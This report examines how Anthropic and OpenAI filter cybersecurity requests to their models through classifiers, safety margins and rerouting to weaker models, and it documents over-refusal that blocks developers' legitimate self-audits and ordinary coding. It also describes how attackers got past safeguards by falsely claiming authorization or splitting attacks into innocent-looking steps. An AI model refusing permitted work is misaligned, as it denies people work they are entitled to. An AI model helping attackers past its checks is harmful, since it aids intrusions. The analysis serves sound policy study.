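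This test is much easier to apply than high uplift because the model can usually tell source code from a binary. But it is only a rough guide to who is asking. Anyone, including an attacker, can download the source of an open-source project, and some legitimate users have only a binary. For example, the invoicing application might use a closed commercial library to produce its PDFs. The developer can audit the code that calls the library, but a search inside the library may trigger the classifiers. Anthropic blocks searches of binaries even though it acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for them.

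Anthropic's test results fit the decision to allow searching and restrict exploitation. On these tests, Opus 5 was about as good at finding memory errors as Mythos 5, which Anthropic withholds from the public, but much worse at exploiting them. In one internal test, models had to find memory errors in open-source programs and then exploit them. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 achieved at least a crash in 79.4% of trials and Mythos 5 in 80.0%. But Mythos 5 took over a program's flow of execution, the highest grade, 13 times, and Opus 5 did so four times. In a test on known flaws in an older version of Firefox, Mythos 5 wrote 221 working exploits in 250 attempts and Opus 5 wrote 131. Once Opus 5 was on general sale, many flaws that Mythos 5 could find were no longer high-uplift by Anthropic's definition.

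Anthropic extended the permission to Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It said the model's safeguards would produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but more than Opus 5's, because it had kept a wider safety margin for the stronger model. Fable 5.2, released in November, kept the main restrictions. Help Net Security reported that its classifiers still block penetration testing and exploit generation, and TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* also lists some research on binaries.

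Reading source code for flaws could initially trigger a switch, but in less than six months Anthropic had expressly allowed it on all its strongest public models. These changes helped much less with step three.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI described its limits for GPT-5.3-Codex in less detail. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and also relied on the monitors that rerouted suspicious traffic. It listed penetration testing, vulnerability research, large-scale scanning, malware analysis and threat intelligence as examples of dual-use work, and said these techniques should be available for improving security.

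These rules did not distinguish source code from binaries, or finding a flaw from proving it. OpenAI considered it potentially high-risk both for a developer to read their own invoice code and for a professional to attack a client's network. OpenAI also warned that the monitors might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Developers had to try a request to learn how the monitors would treat it.

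eWeek reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits. Taken literally, that refusal would rule out step three, where Anthropic permits at least some demonstrations. Anthropic's written policy is therefore probably more permissive for a self-audit. But its classifiers can still block a permitted demonstration, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

### The safety margin

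The classifier judges how harmful each request is and blocks those above a threshold. If Anthropic set the threshold exactly where potentially harmful requests begin, any such request that the classifier judged slightly too leniently would get through. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold lower. The safety margin is the resulting band of probably harmless requests that a provider blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through.

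Anthropic made this band much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. It expected the extra blocks to frustrate users but accepted this so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. A harmless request gets through only if it looks very clearly safe.

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. A user who gets slightly past the classifier may only get help with something inside the margin, which was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic judged that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this minor kind, including the one that had led to the export controls.

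Much low-risk dual use falls within the margin, which is why Anthropic blocks much of a category it considers of little concern. Benign requests can fall within the margin too. TecnoAndroid reports that Fable 5.1 rerouted a simple request to log in to a cloud server, supposedly because it was high-risk, even though Fable had set up the cloud account itself. Anthropic lists cloud administration as a benign use. The classifier may have badly misclassified the request, or it may have scored it as slightly suspicious and applied the margin as intended. The user sees the same switch to Opus 4.8 in either case.

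Anthropic can widen or narrow the margin without changing its list of forbidden uses. It has already narrowed a similar margin for biology, and reported that the classifier then triggered on many fewer harmless biology requests than at Fable 5's launch. The same audit request can therefore get a different result a month later, even if the published rules have not changed.

### When blocking a harmless-looking request pays

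A short calculation shows why a provider might block a request that is almost certainly harmless. Let p be the chance that the request is harmful, H the harm done if the provider allows a harmful request, and B the benefit lost if it blocks a legitimate one. Allowing the request costs p × H on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × B. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

or, after dividing both sides by (1 − p) × H,

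p / (1 − p) > B / H

The left side is the odds that the request is harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's help saves a developer $100 in time, while helping an attacker leads to $100,000 in damage. H is then a thousand times B, and blocking is the better choice when the odds exceed one in a thousand, so a provider that is 99.8% sure a request is harmless should still block it. If H were only ten times B, the provider should allow any request with less than about a 9% chance of being harmful.

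The width of the margin therefore depends heavily on the ratio of H to B, which Anthropic does not estimate when it explains the margin. The ratio is easy to overstate, because H should include only the damage that the block prevents. If an attacker can get equally good help from another model, H is close to zero however serious the attack is. B can also be much larger than the developer's lost time. If the ownership check stays missing because the audit stopped, the customers whose invoices leak are harmed too. But one successful misuse may harm thousands of organisations if it targets a widely used component.

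A provider's own losses also differ from everyone else's. In June, Anthropic had to withdraw two models for more than two weeks over a bypass that, in its view, exposed only routine defensive work. When it blocks a harmless audit, it loses some goodwill and perhaps a subscription, while the developer and the developer's customers bear most of the harm. A company that counts mainly its own losses will use a larger H and a smaller B, and so choose a wider margin than the public interest requires. This may partly explain the stricter classifier of 30 June, alongside Anthropic's stated concern about misuse.

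### How fallback changes the sum

The calculation so far assumes that a blocked user gets nothing. With a fallback, the developer still gets an answer from the weaker model, and so does an attacker. Only the difference between the two models counts on each side. If B₁ and H₁ are the benefit and harm with the chosen model, and B₂ and H₂ are the same quantities with the substitute, switching pays when

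p / (1 − p) > (B₁ − B₂) / (H₁ − H₂)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the strong model's possible harm is a thousand times its benefit, and that the weaker model provides 80% of the benefit but only 10% of the harm. Switching to the weaker model loses the developer a fifth of the benefit and prevents nine tenths of the harm. The threshold for flagging a request falls from odds of one in 1,000 to about one in 4,500, so the provider should flag even more requests than it would if it had to refuse them outright. With a good substitute, the developer loses less from each false positive, but the provider has a reason to cause more of them.

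Switching to the weaker model prevents little harm if that model is nearly as useful to an attacker as the strong one. For example, if it provides 80% of the strong model's benefit and 95% of its harm, the threshold rises to about one in 250.

The same reasoning supports Anthropic's interest in uplift. Both models can probably find and demonstrate a missing ownership check, so switching between them makes little difference to anyone. The mixed-up PDFs are different because the strong model may offer much more to both the developer and an attacker, so the provider has to weigh helping one against helping the other.

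Anthropic reports that its classifiers flagged requests so consistently in its tests of cyber capability that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. It concluded that Fable 5.1 helps attackers no more than the older model does on such tasks. When the classifiers flag a developer's legitimate request, the developer also gets no advantage from paying for Fable.

The formula also assumes that the developer knows which model answered. If not, false reassurance lowers B₂ and may even make it negative.

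A provider can also reduce H without switching models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can access and steer a model directly, and that the risk is much lower when they receive only particular outputs, such as a patch or a security alert. Claude Security, a scanning product that suggests patches for people to review, gives customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan the benefit of Mythos in roughly this way. Much of the invoicing audit could run on the stronger model for these customers, but a two-person firm may well not have an Enterprise plan.

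### Few attackers among many developers

The threshold applies to a single request. The total number of harmless requests blocked also depends on how rare attackers are. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious and the rest are legitimate. On a looser setting, its classifier catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones. On a stricter setting, it catches 99% and wrongly flags 10%.

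| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked | 900 | 990 |
| Malicious requests missed | 100 | 10 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 19,980 | 99,900 |
| Malicious share of all blocks | 4.3% | 1.0% |

Even with the looser setting, more than 95% of blocked requests are legitimate, because the 2% false positive rate applies to legitimate users, who outnumber attackers 999 to 1. A block is therefore weak evidence that a developer's request is suspicious.

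The stricter setting stops 90 more malicious requests and 79,920 more legitimate ones, or 888 legitimate requests for each extra malicious one. The looser setting blocks, on average, about 22 legitimate requests for each malicious one it catches. The last few malicious requests look the most like ordinary work, so any filter strict enough to stop them also stops much of that work.

The stricter setting's 888 extra blocks are worthwhile only if H is more than 888 times B, so they are narrowly justified at a ratio of 1,000 but not at 500. If requests are instead switched to a fallback model that preserves 80% of the benefit, switching 888 of them loses about as much benefit as blocking 178 outright. The stricter setting then looks much better, provided the weaker model is of little use to the attacker.

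These figures count all requests as separate and equally important, which makes the strict setting look better than it is. A blocked attacker can try again later or use another provider's model, so 90 extra blocks do not mean 90 prevented attacks. An honest developer is more likely to give up on that part of the audit.

Moving the boundary reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. In the example, a classifier that caught 99% of malicious requests and flagged only 2% of legitimate ones would match the strict setting's 990 catches but block only 19,980 legitimate requests. Anthropic has been working towards this with two stages of checking. On Fable 5.1, a probe examines the model's internal activity on all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The system then combines the results from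 both to decide what to block. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agent tasks because these make widespread abuse possible. An AI-assisted audit is also a long agent task, so this emphasis might make audits more likely to be blocked.

Anthropic says that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in early testing, and that the newer model's safeguards are just as robust. If both claims are true, most of the eliminated blocks had been stopping harmless work, and better classifiers removed them without letting noticeably more attacks through.

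## What filters react to: wording, stated permission and technical content

A request does not show who owns the code, so a filter, whether a trained refusal or a separate classifier, can use only the wording, what users say about themselves, and the technical work they want done. It can block fewer honest developers without letting more attackers through only if the two groups' requests differ in at least one of these.

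### Attack vocabulary

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The students had permission for their work, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake. Three models from 2024 refused 291 of the prompts, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the time, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

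Campbell and colleagues searched the prompts for eleven words common in descriptions of attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "bypass". Models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained at least one of these words and 11.2% of the rest. The researchers describe the two groups as semantically equivalent, but the groups contain different requests rather than matched pairs, so a student who typed "exploit" may also have wanted something riskier.

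A list of forbidden words cannot be the main explanation for these refusals. The published rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained a listed word, and that models refused about 37 of them. The other 250 or so refusals, nearly nine in ten, were of prompts with none of the words.

Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from a prompt whether a model would refuse it. They scored each one by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A classifier based only on whether a prompt contained attack words or a claim of authorization scored 0.572. One that used the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, scored 0.827. Adding all the researchers' other labels to the embedding raised the score only to 0.842.

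The keyword classifier scores low, even though prompts containing the keywords are refused much more often, because the keywords are rare. By the same arithmetic, they appear in about 13% of refused prompts and 4% of answered ones, so most prompts contain no keywords for the classifier to use. The embeddings do better because refused prompts resemble each other. Among the ten nearest neighbours of a refused prompt, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% for an answered prompt.

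Campbell and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests whose meaning is close to that of harmful ones. That is plausible, but embeddings also reflect wording, including many suspicious terms outside the list of eleven. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that a short list of trigger words causes refusals than against the idea that vocabulary in general does. In the invoicing audit, a model could still refuse a plainly worded request to fetch another test user's invoice.

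Two experiments that changed single words give better evidence that wording itself affects refusals. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added one unrelated harmful word to the end of prompts that eight small open-weight models had answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. When the researchers replaced one word with a synonym in harmless prompts that a model had refused, refusals fell by 3 to 28 points. The prompts covered many kinds of harm and the models were small, so the effects may differ in size for security work or the largest models.

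Training can produce such effects. In an experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers trained models on responses to 256 harmful queries. About 51 of the queries contained a chosen keyword, and only the responses to those included an explicit statement of refusal. The trained models complied less often with harmless queries containing the keyword, while their behaviour on other queries hardly changed. A provider whose training examples of cyberattacks often contain the word "exploit" could easily create a similar link between that word and refusal by accident.

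### Refusals by task, and how far to trust them

Campbell and colleagues also sorted the prompts by task. Models refused 22.7% of requests about vulnerability assessment, the task closest to a self-audit. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, 34.3% about malware analysis, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis.

Hardening is an odd task to top this list, since it involves things like shutting down unneeded services and tightening settings. The method of detecting refusals may partly explain the result. The software counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of a set of phrases, including "could be used for" and "potentially malicious", so a helpful answer warning that an open port could be used for an attack would count as a refusal.

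Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The software had flagged half of them as refusals, while the human majority counted 35% as refusals, and the two agreed on 80% of the responses. So people rejected 35 of the 100 flagged responses and found five refusals among the 100 unflagged ones. The researchers therefore call their rates upper bounds, but they may not be, because unflagged responses are a much larger share of the full dataset than of the sample. If the error rates were the same in the full dataset, the software would have wrongly flagged about 102 responses and missed about 105 refusals, and these errors would roughly cancel out. The overall rate of 12% could then be about right even though many individual labels were wrong. The rates for single tasks would be less reliable because they are based on fewer prompts.

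The study's age is a larger problem, because it tested what models declined to do in 2024, and a developer today is more likely to be blocked by a separate classifier than by the model itself. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, seven of them from Anthropic and OpenAI, on a benchmark built from 430 vulnerable programs. Of the 5,614 refusals recorded for those seven, 5,586 came from provider filters and fallbacks and only 28 from the models themselves.

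### Claims of permission

Campbell and colleagues found that indicating permission seemed to backfire. The models they tested refused 21.8% of prompts with a sign of authorization and 11.6% of prompts without one. The signs included "blue team" (the defending side), "authorized" and the competition's name, but also phrases such as "our system", which developers might well use about their own application.

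Models refused 50.0% of prompts with both a sign of authorization and an attack word, the highest refusal rate, compared with 28.7% of prompts with an attack word but no such sign. But the published rates imply that only about ten prompts had both, of which models refused about five. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 80%.

The researchers also had an AI model rewrite the prompts to remove signs of authorization, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence because the tasks stayed nearly the same. It would be stronger if the researchers had also rewritten the prompts with the authorization left in, since a rewrite can change other things. In their published example, a student wants a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network. The original mentions a competition try-out and the training of "cyber athletes",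 and the rewrite replaces this with a challenge to improve the group's skills. A cautious provider might want to refuse that request no matter who made it.

Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations for this authorization paradox. A justification may mark a request as sensitive, or models may have learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks. If the second is right, the extra suspicion could be statistically sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 1,000 is malicious, and that half of attackers claim permission but only 5% of honest users do. Among a million requests, 500 malicious and 49,950 honest ones would include the claim. About 1% of requests with the claim would then be malicious, which is ten times the share among all requests, but the other 99% would come from people telling the truth.

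Some attackers claim to have permission. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was taking part in defensive testing. Anyone can make this claim, so if a filter let people through for making it, other attackers would soon make it too. Even someone with a genuine record of security work may be an attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into.

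However, a filter that ignores what users say gives honest developers no way to correct its mistakes. The problem is worse when an agent does the audit. A developer might give the agent standing instructions that describe the project and its owner, which the agent would send with every request. Campbell and colleagues warn that such instructions could increase refusals, and that an agent working alone cannot rephrase its request or ask someone for help.

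Other studies suggest that the paradox is not universal. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which researchers told four models that they were doing authorized penetration testing. No refusal persisted after the software restated the authorization once. The study did not compare this with other framings of the task, so the models might have complied without being told this. Zhang and colleagues found that adding words that suggested authorization or defence neither measurably lowered refusals nor raised them much.

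In the most recent test, Saebo and colleagues put four different explanations before the same requests: the user was a student with an assignment, a member of the software's own security team, a penetration tester with written permission from a client, or a researcher running a benchmark. The second almost exactly describes a developer auditing their own code. The explanations hardly changed the behaviour of GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 and an open-weight DeepSeek model.

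Opus 5.5 became stricter when requests included an explanation. Of the 73 requests that the benchmark treats as safe (finding flaws, or writing proofs that leave an attacker with much still to do), it helped with 39 without an explanation and between 27 and 37 with one. GPT-5.6 Terra became more lenient towards risky requests, refusing 42 of 77 without an explanation and between 16 and 39 with one. Each figure comes from a single run on 50 programs, so a drop from 39 to 37 is not meaningful, but the drops to 27 and 16 are harder to attribute to chance.

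None of these results gives developers a reason to rely on explaining their requests. Explanations did not get Opus 5.5 to help with any more safe work, and they mainly made GPT-5.6 Terra help more with the requests that a provider has most reason to refuse. The obvious alternative to trusting users' explanations is to check their identity.

### Grading the technical content

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* proposes ignoring stated purpose altogether. The researchers, most of them at the security lab Irregular, had experts write benign, ambiguous and malicious requests and grade what each would accomplish. Whenever two requests had the same grades but seemed to deserve different treatment, the experts revised the grading scheme. The final scheme has five dimensions.

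Offensive action contribution is the share of an attack's total work that the model would do. Offensive risk is the expected harm if the user is an attacker, taking into account how far the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it and how soon anyone would notice. Technical complexity is the level of expertise in the model's response, from a layperson's to that of a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Defensive benefit is how much the response could improve the user's security. The last dimension, expected frequency for legitimate users, is how often honest people make such a request.

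The researchers illustrate the first dimension with four requests about a private Python codebase. A scan for syntax errors and unused imports contributes nothing to an attack. A scan for the OWASP Top 10 flaws makes a minimal contribution, because it could show an attacker where to look but provides no exploit. The contribution becomes meaningful if the user also asks for an exploit for each flaw. If the user then asks the model to find vulnerable targets online and run the exploits against them, the model is automating nearly the whole attack. The codebase and the opening words hardly change across these requests, but a filter based on the work requested could allow the second and stop the fourth.

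The framework lets each provider decide which combinations of grades to allow. One sample policy, which the researchers consider highly restrictive, permits only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. More permissive policies use all five dimensions.

The table shows illustrative grades on these dimensions for two steps of the invoicing audit and, for comparison, a request for an exploit of a memory error in a popular image library.

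| Dimension | Find missing ownership checks in the code | Request another test user's invoice on a local copy | Exploit a memory error in an image library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Minimal | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Low | Low | High |
| Technical complexity | One to three years' experience | Little or none | Ten years' experience or more |
| Defensive benefit | Significant | Moderate | Moderate |
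| Expected frequency for legitimate users | Quite common | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

A rule against "exploit generation" would treat the last two columns alike, although they have little in common. The request for the invoice carries out much of an attack, but anyone who can use a browser could do the same by hand, and the flaw affects one firm's customers. The exploit for the image library would save an attacker weeks and might work against thousands of products. Under this scheme, a provider could reasonably help with step three of the audit and restrict the exploit for the library.

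The Task Weaponization Score that Saebo and colleagues use would give nearly the opposite answer. It rates proofs of concept from 1 to 4, giving higher scores to those that need less further work to cause real damage. A malformed image that only crashes a program scores 1. The test invoice the developer requested would presumably score 4, because it is already a complete exploit. The score doesn't account for how easily an attacker could have produced the same thing without help.

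An experiment by Saebo and colleagues suggests that this omission matters. They asked two open-weight models to write exploits, with and without a working proof of concept to start from. For flaws with a score of 4, the proof raised one model's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27, but the other's only from 21 to 26. An attacker using the second model would therefore gain fairly little from a proof written by a provider's stronger model, even though the proof gets the highest danger rating.

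Experts also disagree about the grades, and a classifier trained on such labels will learn those disagreements. When pairs of security researchers scored the same proof of concept on the four-point scale, they gave the same score 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether it was above or below the benchmark's risk threshold 82.4% of the time. The experts behind the five-dimension framework disagreed about how much skill a standard method of extracting password data requires, and the paper calls their estimates of legitimate frequency highly subjective.

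The framework's decision to disregard intent is also open to objection. Its researchers asked three frontier models to search cloud storage for files with names suggesting passwords, download them and erase the access logs. The models complied with the request alone but refused when it followed an openly malicious introduction. The researchers treat this as an inconsistency because the actions were identical, and it is certainly alarming that the models complied at all. But refusing after an admission of bad intent is sensible. Attackers gain a good deal by claiming permission and nothing by confessing, so a provider can give weight to a confession and still discount a claim of permission.

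Attackers can also split the work into steps that each get a low grade. In the 2025 espionage campaign, they gave Claude small, innocent-looking tasks and withheld the overall purpose. The framework's researchers acknowledge that grading one prompt at a time cannot catch this, and recommend also monitoring whole sequences of requests.

### Same code, different answers

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a model can give different answers to the same request about the same code, which suggests that it does not judge requests by technical content alone. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to audit more than fifty of its own code repositories. Anthropic had supplied the model without the extra safeguards it puts on generally available models, so the refusals came from the model itself.

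Mythos Preview at first refused to look for vulnerabilities in one project. It agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code had not changed. In another case it found and confirmed several serious memory errors, then refused to write an exploit to demonstrate them. It gave a different answer when Cloudflare framed that request differently. Cloudflare says the outcome can vary even when a user repeats a request exactly, because the model's responses are partly random.

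Cloudflare concluded that these refusals are real but too inconsistent to be a complete safety boundary, and that generally available models with strong cyber skills need additional safeguards. It gives a few examples and no rates, so we can't tell how often Mythos Preview behaved this way. The conclusion doesn't depend on a rate, because if refusals are partly random, an attacker can keep asking, while an honest developer may take the first refusal as final.

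Separate classifiers are supposed to provide the missing consistency. On Saebo and colleagues' benchmark, some did so by ignoring differences in content. Five of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, refused all 430 requests for a proof of concept, even the 157 that the experts had rated as leaving most of an attacker's work undone. Anthropic's policy permits some demonstrations of flaws, so at least some of these blocks probably went beyond it.

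The other two models distinguished poorly between levels of risk. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the lower-risk proofs and 13% of the higher-risk ones, a small difference in the right direction. Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the lower-risk proofs but 76% of the higher-risk ones. A developer who needs a demonstration of a harmless crash may therefore be refused by both Opus 5.5 and the older Opus 4.8.

A classifier can also misjudge a request's purpose because of the material it contains. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in in July 2026, it sent the attacker's commands and exploit code to commercial models for analysis, and the providers blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The material was dangerous, but the requested analysis was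 purely defensive. A filter that assessed the requested work would have had reason to allow it.

### The author and the thief

Even a perfect assessment of content cannot establish who owns the code. Suppose the developer of the invoicing application and someone who has stolen its source code upload the same files, say the code is their own, and ask the model to find missing ownership checks. All five grades are the same for both because they depend only on the request. However well it is trained, a filter that judges only content must therefore allow both requests or refuse both.

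Circumstantial evidence does little to distinguish a developer from someone who has stolen the code. Stolen code comes with the author's comments and perhaps the whole version history, and the thief can ask for a patch to make the request look legitimate. Anthropic permits users to look for flaws on the condition that they own the code, but this doesn't stop a thief in practice.

Thieves studying stolen code must be a tiny minority of the people who upload private code, though they do exist. Anthropic's September report on misuse describes a group, apparently connected to Russian intelligence, that stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering the product. A thief could also use an open-weight model to find a flaw such as a missing ownership check. For ordinary flaws in an ordinary web application, it is probably better to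 help both owners and thieves than to refuse both.

Later in the session, the code's author wants a patch, a permanent test and a search for similar mistakes, all on a local copy, while the thief wants other people's invoices, which are on a live server. A filter that followed the whole session could allow the search for flaws and intervene when the agent turned to a server that the user had shown no sign of running.

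There is some evidence that attackers' later requests can identify them. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The most dangerous users stood out by the techniques they asked for, especially moving from one compromised machine to others. The 54 who did this had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Users' technical skill and the number of techniques they used were much weaker indicators of risk. An audit of the invoicing application does not involve moving between compromised machines, so a filter could flag requests for that without affecting the developer.

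However, Guru and colleagues compared attackers with other attackers, so their figures do not show how well the same signs would separate attackers from honest developers. They also expect requests to become less informative as attackers build software that chains many ordinary-looking steps into an autonomous attack. The most dangerous operation in their data used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users used about as many.

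The provider also does little to protect the invoices by waiting for the thief to act differently from the developer. Once the model has pointed out which page lacks the check, the thief can change the number in the address bar without the model's help, so the attack never passes through a filter. With a memory error in an image library, the thief still needs an exploit that takes expert skill to write and would probably ask the model for it, which gives the provider a second chance to refuse. But the library's author may need the same exploit to find out how serious the error is, and up to that point the two have sent identical requests. The provider could tell them apart only by using something from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity.

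## What developers reported during 2026

Throughout 2026, developers described encounters with these filters in forum threads, bug reports and social media posts. Only a few were auditing their own code. Others were doing professional security research, and many were writing software with no obvious connection to security.

### February: Codex users moved to GPT-5.2

On 12 February, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a customer on its Pro plan noticed that Codex had become much slower and felt different. They turned on Codex's logs and found a completed response that listed GPT-5.2 as the model. They posted the log line on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), but didn't mention what they had been working on. According to a later comment, the rerouting came back even after the user verified their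 identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access to the stronger model.

In another Hacker News thread, started by usefulposter, the commenter connorshinn wrote that a bug at OpenAI had wrongly flagged some users for cyber abuse. Connorshinn added that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it and that most people did not need to do anything, but gave no source. If this is right, some of the February complaints were about the bug and are weak evidence of how strict OpenAI meant to be.

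OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and wanted very few users to need identity verification. But in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user accused the company of taking back access through "false triggers about cybersecurity". In another thread, *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a user had been trying for three days to select the new model in the cloud version of Codex. A person who replied blamed the identity check, saying it required a government ID and a selfie video, and complained that "Paying $2400 a year is not enough". But someone then pointed out that the same model was available in the command-line version, so the problem may have been unrelated to security.

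Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* cites four similar complaints from Codex's public bug tracker, dated February to April. One user was tidying up the interface code of their own application and had asked nothing about security. Another was working on an entry for a machine-learning competition, and a third on a video-downloading program that used the developer's own browser cookies. OpenAI's team thanked the first user and said the report would help it tune the classifier.

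Vaughan also lists likely triggers, including code for logins, cookies and user sessions, but offers no evidence beyond the complaints. If the list is roughly right, it is a problem for self-audits, because a developer checking which users can open which invoices has to work in that code.

### April: blocked sessions in Claude Code

In early April, Claude Code began blocking security work that it had allowed a few days earlier. PiunikaWeb reported that Tim Becker, a security researcher, tried to resume several exploit-development sessions and each time got an error about "violative cyber content". The model was probably Opus 4.6, because Anthropic didn't release Opus 4.7 until later that month.

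Earlier content in a conversation could cause a block even if the new message was harmless. Researchers then had to start a new session, which one of them called "absolutely obnoxious". A GitHub complaint dated 5 April described agents failing when they came across security-related material in a codebase. A developer known as Theo reported that Claude Code produced an error when he asked it to analyse its own source code. Anthropic acknowledged that its new protections might flag some legitimate defensive work and offered a form for requesting an exemption.

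Anthropic later classed writing exploits as high-risk work, so it may well have intended to stop Becker's sessions. The effect of earlier content matters more for self-audits, because by the time a developer asks for a patch, the conversation already contains a detailed discussion of the flaw and perhaps a working test of it.

Becker argued that the blocks don't stop the attackers they are meant to stop, since sophisticated attackers run their own models and would not reveal an unknown flaw to Anthropic by asking Claude to exploit it. That may be true of the most careful attackers, but the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied show that many less careful ones use Claude.

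When Opus 4.7 came out, people who did no security work also began to complain. On the forum of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several providers, a developer wrote in *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"* that the new model rejected every action on an internal software project. The developer had used Opus 4.6 on the same project for several weeks without a problem, but could no longer switch back to it. Another user reported the same error.

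Cursor's reply to a similar complaint, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, is more informative than most individual reports. Cursor said that the error came directly from Anthropic, that Opus 4.7 had noticeably stricter filters than Opus 4.6, and that it was seeing "a lot of false positives on legit code" from other users too. It suggested switching to another model. Cursor had some reason to blame its supplier, but it also sells access to Opus 4.7 and gains nothing from making the model look worse than it is.

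*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) is one of the few accounts that include both the blocked task and the full error message. Helton asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new configuration options for Git hooks, small programs that the version-control tool Git runs automatically at certain points. Claude Code blocked the request and suggested editing it, starting a new session, applying for verified access or switching to Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. Helton applied and got approval for dual-use work a few days later. The classifier may have blocked the request because it resembled a search for attack techniques, since attackers can use hooks to run code on a developer's machine.

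The Register, a technology news site, counted more than 30 complaints about Claude Code posted on GitHub in April, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. The complaints covered biology research and ordinary software development as well as security, so the number involving audits must have been smaller.

### June: Fable 5 and smart contracts

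Smart contract developers noticed at once when Fable 5 launched on 9 June and began sending cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and often controls large sums of money. Anyone can usually read its code, and a flaw can let a thief empty it within minutes, so developers pay for careful audits before release.

The next day, Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* collected several complaints. Joseph Delong, chief executive of Colossus Pay, wrote that Fable 5 "outright refuses to do a smart contract audit" and would not look at his code repository. Banteg, a developer at the crypto project Yearn, said the safeguards stopped every security-related prompt. Taylor Monahan, a specialist in crypto security, concluded that Fable 5 "changes nothing for your average security person". Zeng Jiajun, who founded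 a tool for recovering crypto wallets, found the model too sensitive even for building an ordinary application on the Ethereum blockchain.

Delong described a refusal, but Protos reported that Fable 5 was redirecting such requests to Opus 4.8, so he may have meant only that Fable itself would not do the work. Zeng's requests seem to have been blocked rather than redirected, because he reported error messages about usage policy violations. Anthropic told users that it had accepted "overly broad safeguards" for biology and chemistry to release Fable sooner. Its launch rule for cybersecurity was also very broad.

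Security professionals had similar trouble with smaller tasks. Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, described two cases from TechCrunch's reporting. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, wrote that Fable rejected anything even indirectly related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, said Fable treated a request to write secure code as cybersecurity work and handed it to the weaker model. He thought the filter was reacting to keywords, but called the restrictions understandable.

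Suiche's example is more worrying for self-audits than Palmiotti's. If asking for secure code is enough to trigger the switch, developers who ask for it get a weaker model than those who never mention security.

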